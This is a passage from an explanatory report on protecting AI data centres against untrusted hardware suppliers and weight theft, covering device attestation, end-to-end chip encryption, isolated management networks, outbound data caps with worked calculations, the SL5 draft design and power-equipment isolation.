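Staff can do the last check, attestation, when they first switch the device on. Attestation lets a device prove which hardware it is and which firmware it has loaded. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how it works for routers, switches and firewalls. The device needs a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or something equivalent.

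1. In the factory, the TPM generates a private key that never leaves it, and a matching public key. The maker signs a certificate that links the public key to the device's serial number.
2. When the device starts, a small piece of trusted code calculates the hash of the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call each of these hashes a measurement.
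3. The TPM combines the measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice.
4. The operator's checking computer sends the device a random number. The TPM signs a report that contains this number and the register's value, so the device cannot reuse an old report.
5. The checking computer verifies the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware version.

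The register in step 3 works as follows. If *R* is its current value and *m* is the hash of the next piece of firmware, the new value is

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. If someone changes one piece of the firmware, the final value changes too. Malware that loads later cannot repair it, because it would need to find an input that produces exactly the right hash.

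Attestation would detect a switch whose firmware was replaced during shipping, or a counterfeit switch with no valid certificate. It would usually miss an added chip that left the measured firmware unchanged. It also reports only the device's state at startup, so it would miss an attacker who breaks in later and changes only what is in memory. Attestation also depends on the device's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that someone who extracts a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A stolen key would also let an attacker forge firmware reports.

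### When the maker is the suspect

Someone has to tell the checking computer which certificate to accept and which measurements are correct. Fedorkow and colleagues expect the device's maker to provide both in most cases. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing v5.0* (2026) describes this arrangement. NVIDIA's root certificate authenticates an intermediate certificate, which authenticates a certificate for each manufacturing facility. The facility's certificate then authenticates the device's key. NVIDIA also supplies the correct measurements.

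A successful check proves that the firmware is the maker's and that nobody has tampered with it. If the maker has put a backdoor in its official release, the measurements still match and the device passes.

An operator can reduce this dependence by having an independent laboratory examine one firmware version and using that version's measurements as the standard. Attestation would then show whether every unit had loaded that version, which would make it harder for a maker to send one customer different firmware. The operator can also install its own keys. But the first piece of code in step 2 still comes from the maker, and nothing measures it. A dishonest maker could write that code to report the approved version while running another.

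Attestation is therefore much more useful for an American switch that might be intercepted on its way to the customer than for a Chinese inverter whose maker is under suspicion.

### Which devices support it

Support is best in switches and network cards. Many devices report their measurements through a protocol called SPDM, which became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. Some switches also have secure boot, a related feature that prevents software from starting without a valid signature. Covolato and Mahabaleshwar describe both features for switches from the American company Arista. However, Arista's *Platform Specific Security Features Guide* lists models on which secure boot is off by default, so buyers of those models have to turn it on.

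| Equipment | What the maker offers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 and BlueField-3 network cards | Attestation | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA NVLink 6 switch chip | Attestation | NVIDIA |
| Arista switches | Attestation service and secure boot, depending on the model | Covolato and Mahabaleshwar |
| Cisco Nexus 9000 switches | A maker-signed identity that exposes counterfeits | Cisco |
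| Cisco 6000 switches | The same identity, plus secure boot that is on by default | Cisco |
| Optical transceivers | No common standard yet | OIF |
| UPS units, inverters, relays | Unclear; varies by maker | – |

An attestation report may not cover everything in a device. According to NVIDIA, the TPM on an NVIDIA switch tray measures some of the start-up settings and the programs that load the operating system, while separate security chips report on other components.

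Transceivers are well behind on authentication. OIF, an industry group that writes shared specifications for optical equipment, started a project in February 2026 to add authentication and encryption to the interface through which a switch manages its transceivers (OIF, 2026). The two agreements it approved at its third-quarter meeting covered other subjects (*OIF advances optical interoperability*, PIC Magazine, 2026). A maker may have its own way of proving a transceiver's identity, but an operator that buys from five makers might then need five systems.

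Buyers of power equipment have to ask each maker what they can check. Some industrial controllers, including some of those attacked in Poland, can at least reject firmware that lacks a valid signature.

### What the standards ask for, and who can afford it

Security Level 5 (SL5), the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. It takes most of its supply-chain rules from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. On this basis, an AI company would:

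- keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and reassess them continuously;
- buy from approved manufacturers, and from more than one where the market allows;
- inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

SL5's most detailed acceptance test applies to AI chips. The buyer tests a sample of chips to check that the rest of the server cannot read their protected memory, that attestation works, and that they reject unsigned code. A company would have to design its own equivalent test for a switch or a UPS.

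Most buyers could not meet some of the other requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want vetting for outside engineers who develop critical components, but a company that sells millions of transceivers is unlikely to let one customer vet its staff. If no supplier is acceptable, they suggest that the AI company develop the component itself, but only the largest companies could do this. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

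Teardowns are also easier for large buyers to afford. If a transceiver costs $1,000, opening 1,000 of them destroys $1 million of equipment. That adds 1% to the transceiver bill for a site with 100,000 of them, but 50% for a site with 2,000. Companies could share the cost. If ten of them each opened 1,000 transceivers of the same model and published the results, the upper bound on the share of transceivers that had been altered across their combined purchases would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%.

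Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that a single company cannot justify commercially, and a shared inspection laboratory would be a reasonable candidate. The nearest precedent is Britain's Huawei centre, but Huawei gave that centre money and source code, and an ordinary buyer cannot count on a supplier to do the same.

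## How can an operator limit the harm from equipment it cannot trust?

Inspection and attestation both miss some kinds of tampering, so a careful operator also plans for the possibility that one of its devices is compromised, without knowing which one. It needs measures that work regardless of who made the device or how the attacker got into it. Most of these measures also protect against ordinary break-ins through Western products.

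To prevent data theft, the operator can make data unreadable to the devices that carry it, or block those devices from sending it out. Disruption is harder to prevent because any device can stop working. The operator then needs a backup that can do the same job.

### Encryption that ends inside the AI chips

Two AI chips in different racks can use end-to-end encryption to exchange part of a model through a switch the operator does not trust. Each chip first proves its identity by attestation, and the two agree on a key. The sending chip encrypts the data before it leaves, and only the receiving chip can decrypt it. A hostile switch could still count the messages and record when they pass. If each message also carries an authentication code, the receiver will reject any message a switch has altered.

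The chips must also protect data from the rest of their server, which an attacker could take over through a compromised BMC. Thiergart and colleagues specify that the chip blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and restores access only after it has finished encrypting the results.

Encryption slows the chips down only when they exchange data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared the same work with protection on and off:

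| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip | Under 1% |
| Answering users with a large model, at realistic answer lengths | About 3.6% |
| Training on eight chips | 10% to 13% |

When a model reads a question, its chips exchange a lot of data and have to wait for the encryption. When it writes the answer, they spend most of their time waiting for memory anyway, so encryption barely slows them. Training involves constant exchange, and a slowdown of 10% to 13% would add roughly nine to twelve days to a 90-day run. The tests used a single server, so they do not show the slowdown for a cluster of 100,000 chips. An operator would also have to give up SHARP, an NVIDIA feature that uses the switches to add up the chips' corrections.

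NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, including NVLink. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling it in the second half of 2026. But those connections are all inside the rack, and the transceivers that worry officials carry traffic between racks. A buyer therefore needs to ask whether the chips encrypt that traffic too. If they do not, MACsec can at least hide the data from the transceivers.

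Gekker and colleagues say that most current work on confidential computing concerns models that answer users, although training handles equally sensitive material. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. For example, staff may find it harder to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the protected area.

The AI chip itself remains a risk because it must decrypt data before using it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features built into chips. An American laboratory may trust NVIDIA, but a Chinese operator that suspects a backdoor in NVIDIA's chips gains little from encryption that NVIDIA designed.

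### A management network with no way out

Even if the AI chips protect the weights, an attacker who controls a BMC can look for passwords and other secrets on the server. The operator can make it hard to send these out by giving the management network its own switches and cables, and a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection unless staff have approved it. Staff log in through one well-guarded computer. BMCs don't need to contact each other, so the switches can let each one reach only the management server. An attacker who took over one BMC would then have to break into that server to reach the others.

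Updates then have to come in as files, which staff download on a separate computer.

Isolation often fails because somebody later adds a connection, such as a contractor's modem. In the Polish attack, a mobile network failed to keep customers' devices apart. An operator can test isolation by putting a computer on the management network and checking that it cannot reach the internet, the UPS units or the customers' servers.

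### A cap on outbound data

If all this fails and an attacker controls the servers that hold the weights, a limit on outbound data still helps. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reason: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The theft takes

*T* = *W* / (*B* × *s*)

days, where *W* is the size of the stolen copy, *B* is the amount of data allowed out per day and *s* is the share of it that the thief can use. Consider a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, slightly less than a 1 Mbit/s link can carry. If the thief can use all of it, a one-terabyte model takes 1,000 / 10 = 100 days.

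Most of the outbound data is answers to users, so the thief would have to hide the weights inside those. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A language model chooses each word partly at random, but a computer can repeat the choice if given the starting number, called a seed. A separate, trusted computer runs the model again with the same seed and compares the answers. Even without tampering, answers vary slightly between machines, which leaves a thief a little room to hide data. On a model with 30 billion weights, this room came to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about one day without it.

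A thief can also compress the weights before copying them out, then repair the model after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired it with extra training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training had used. Its accuracy on a standard test fell by only 1.6%. They describe the compression as 16-fold, starting from 16 bits per weight. The one-terabyte model in this example has a trillion weights at 8 bits each, so the same method would shrink it about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes.

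The table shows how long the theft takes under the cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

| Stolen copy | Thief uses all outbound data | Thief uses 10% | Thief uses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 1,000 GB | 100 days | 2.7 years | 55 years |
| 1.15 bits per weight, 144 GB | 14 days | 144 days | 7.9 years |
| 0.1 bits per weight, 12.5 GB | 30 hours | 12.5 days | 250 days |

The bottom row is speculative. Brown and colleagues extrapolated it from how closely the compressed weights of a larger model matched the originals.

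Slowing a theft helps only if defenders might notice it before it finishes. If they have a chance *p* of noticing it each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At *p* = 5%, that is 0.6% for a theft that takes 100 days, but 49% for one that takes 14. A laboratory worried that thieves will use compression to shorten the theft therefore needs a lower cap, or a cap combined with checks on the answers.

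The cap also has to leave room for customers. If an average answer takes up 4,000 bytes, 10 gigabytes is enough for 2.5 million answers a day, far too few for a popular chatbot. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from a group that studies AI safety, suggests sending less data for each answer. A weaker model, which the company could afford to lose, runs both inside and outside the protected area and predicts what the stronger model will write. The protected side then sends only what the outside copy needs to correct its predictions. A piece of text that the weaker model expected with probability *q* costs about

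−log₂ *q*

bits, so a piece it considered 93% likely costs 0.1 bits. If every piece averaged 0.1 bits and contained four characters, a billion answers would fit into 12.5 gigabytes. Redwood Research treats that rate as an optimistic case. The writer, who is not a security expert, gave the whole scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply making theft impossible without physical access, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

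*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable models send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the reply to the user.

A cap on outbound traffic works only if it covers every connection from every place where the model weights are stored, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. That includes backups and the management network. A cap on the building's fibre would not slow down a mobile modem hidden in a battery container, although the weights would have to reach the container first.

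The device that enforces the cap could be hostile too. Redwood Research suggests using cables that physically cannot carry more than the cap allows, and splitting off some of the light to several independent monitors. Some of these monitors could contain chips from an unusual manufacturing process and show the total on an attached screen, with no network connection.

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" outbound limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but its announcement gave no figure. The company said it expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish the theft before being noticed. It designed these protections mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. The checks on answers and the scheme with the weaker model are still proposals.

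### What SL5 would look like

The SL5 draft of March 2026 combines several of these measures in one design. Its outer layer is a network with no connection to any outside network, including the internet. It can span several sites, but the public cannot use it, so it suits a laboratory whose most valuable models do research internally.

This network contains smaller networks, called "weight enclaves", for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and can run only signed and tested programs. A physical cap limits how much data can leave. The draft sets no figure for the cap, so each organisation would calculate its own from the size of its models. To use less of this allowance, Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the result.

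The equipment stands in rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, which staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that handle the weights are shielded against radio signals, and any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the secure area runs through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

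Data sent between two sites over the wider network passes through two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers. The inner one encrypts the data and the outer one encrypts it again. A hostile outer encryptor therefore receives only encrypted data, and anything a hostile inner one tries to leak must still pass through the outer one. But either encryptor can cut the connection. If each supplier independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that both are is *p*², and the chance that at least one is comes to 2*p* − *p*². For *p* = 5%, adding the second encryptor reduces the chance that compromised equipment could expose the data from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance that it could cut the connection from 5% to 9.75%. A spare pair of the same two models would not help if one supplier disabled all its units at once, so the operator would need a spare pair from other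 suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for encryptors as an open question.

A bigger open question is how to train one model at several sites. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. A trillion corrections at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and sending them out under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would take 200 days. Staff could carry them on drives in hours, but ordinary training exchanges corrections at every step. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training by trial and error could work with one exchange a day. They also ask whether any long-distance link can be safe enough against the most capable states, even with several encryptors.

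SL5 is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and the draft covers only the parts that take longest to prepare. Some of its requirements depend on AI chips that are not yet on sale.

### Power equipment that works without its maker

The SL5 draft leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that its secure rooms share with other rooms. For power equipment, an operator has to rely mostly on ordinary engineering practice.

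The most useful step is to control inverters, batteries and UPS units from a computer on site and block their connections to the maker. A device may be programmed to stop when it cannot reach its maker's server, so the operator should test the equipment with these connections blocked before accepting it. A test of several weeks would expose a device that must check in with the server every week, but could miss one that checks in once a year. With the connections blocked, the maker cannot diagnose faults remotely and the operator has to let technicians in for repairs, so it also needs to check their laptops.

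A one-way data link lets staff monitor temperatures and battery levels remotely without letting commands in. It has a laser at one end and a light detector at the other, with no fibre for the return direction, so no software change can make it carry data backwards. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat important ones. The link should carry data out of a UPS but into systems that hold model weights, so that nothing can leave those systems through it.

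Turning off a radio in the settings is weak protection, since the maker's firmware can turn it back on. Removing the radio module is much better, but it may void the warranty or the safety certificate. If the module is part of the main circuit board, staff can remove the antenna or shield the cabinet, then test whether a signal still gets through. Jamming the signal is illegal in the United States.

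Protective relays need to work independently of the rest of the system. A relay that is wired directly to the breaker and has no network connection will still open the breaker during a short circuit, even if an attacker controls every other computer on site. The same applies to the device that stops a generator from connecting out of step, and to the voltage limit on a battery charger. Engineers then have to visit each device to change a setting, which is inconvenient but also stops a remote attacker from changing it.

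None of this stops a timer or other trigger that the firmware already contains.

### Mixed suppliers and spares

Buying from two makers limits how much equipment one of them can switch off. In a building with two power paths, each path can use UPS units from a different maker, but either path must be able to carry the full load alone. Different brand names don't guarantee that the units are independent, because two brands may use the same controller and firmware.

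An operator that buys transceivers from two makers can limit the harm if one maker's modules fail by putting each maker's modules in a separate hall, in both the servers and the switches that serve them. Suppose the operator instead mixes equal numbers from the two makers at random, and each server has eight network links with a module at each end. If all of one maker's modules fail, the chance that a given server keeps all eight links is (1/2)¹⁶, or about one in 65,000, so nearly every server would lose part of its connection. With separate halls, half the servers would be unaffected. A training run across both halls would stop, but it could restart at half size.

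Spare modules should also come from a second maker. For the $1 billion cluster in the earlier example of what a ban might cost, spares for a tenth of the transceivers would cost $10 million. A tenth of the chips would lose $20 million in value over a year of sitting idle, so the spares would pay for themselves only if they prevented an outage of more than six months. They are a better investment for a company whose customers would leave during an outage. A spare transformer is easier to justify, because a site may need only one and a replacement can take years to arrive. The operator should choose standard voltages so that the spare fits more than one position.

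### Working by hand

In Ukraine in 2015, staff restored power within hours because they could close the breakers by hand. A data centre can practise manual control by unplugging the control network for a day and running the site from the front panels. Staff need printed wiring diagrams, written settings for every relay and a way to talk that does not use the site's own network. They should also practise bypassing the UPS and restarting servers in groups, so that the sudden load does not trip the supply again.

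Staff who keep tested copies of firmware offline can reload a device without asking the maker for a file. Devices should also send their logs to a separate computer as they write them. At the Polish heating plant, resetting the controllers erased the records that investigators needed.

### Which measure covers which threat

| Threat | Main measures | Available now? | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
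| Switch or transceiver reads data | Encryption that ends in the AI chips | Within a rack; buyers must check between racks | Message timing, a hostile AI chip |
| BMC takes over a server | Chip memory closed to the server, isolated management network | Partly; isolation yes | Flaws in the chip's protection, other secrets on the server |
| Compromised servers send out weights | Outbound cap, checks on answers | Early version at Anthropic; checks only proposed | Keys, passwords and code; heavily compressed weights |
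| Encryptor between sites leaks data | Two in a row from different suppliers | Yes | Both suppliers hostile; outages become likelier |
| Maker switches off power equipment | Local control, one-way links, no radios | Yes | Triggers already in the firmware |
| False commands wreck generators or batteries | Independent relays and voltage limits | Yes | Badly set or faulty relays |
| One maker's transceivers all fail | A different maker in each hall, spares | Yes, at a price | Half the capacity, until new modules arrive |
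| Network devices corrupt training | Authentication codes, old checkpoints | Partly | Errors that arise inside the chips |
| China stops selling | Second suppliers, spares | Yes | A long cut-off |

### What to do first

An ordinary operator, such as a company that rents out servers, has more to fear from an outage or a common criminal than from a state that wants model weights. It could reasonably take the measures in this order:

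1. Isolate the management and power networks. This costs little and blocks many attacks on Western products too.
2. Cut off the makers' remote access to power equipment.
3. Practise manual operation and keep tested firmware offline.
4. Check that relays and voltage limits work without the network.
5. Turn on encryption wherever the hardware supports it and the slowdown is small.
6. Add a second supplier when equipment is due for replacement, and buy spares for whatever takes longest to replace.

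A frontier laboratory has to assume that a capable state will try to steal its weights, so its order is different:

1. Isolate every system that holds the weights, including the BMCs and backups.
2. Cap all the outbound connections that remain, and watch them.
3. Encrypt data from chip to chip, even at a cost of 10% or more in training.
4. Take the ordinary operator's measures for power equipment.
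5. Put different suppliers' equipment in separate halls.
6. Build an SL5 facility for the most valuable models.

The SL5 facility comes last because it costs the most and parts of its design are unsettled. But such rooms and chips take years to build, so a laboratory that expects to need them by 2028 would have to start planning now, while it works on the cheaper measures.
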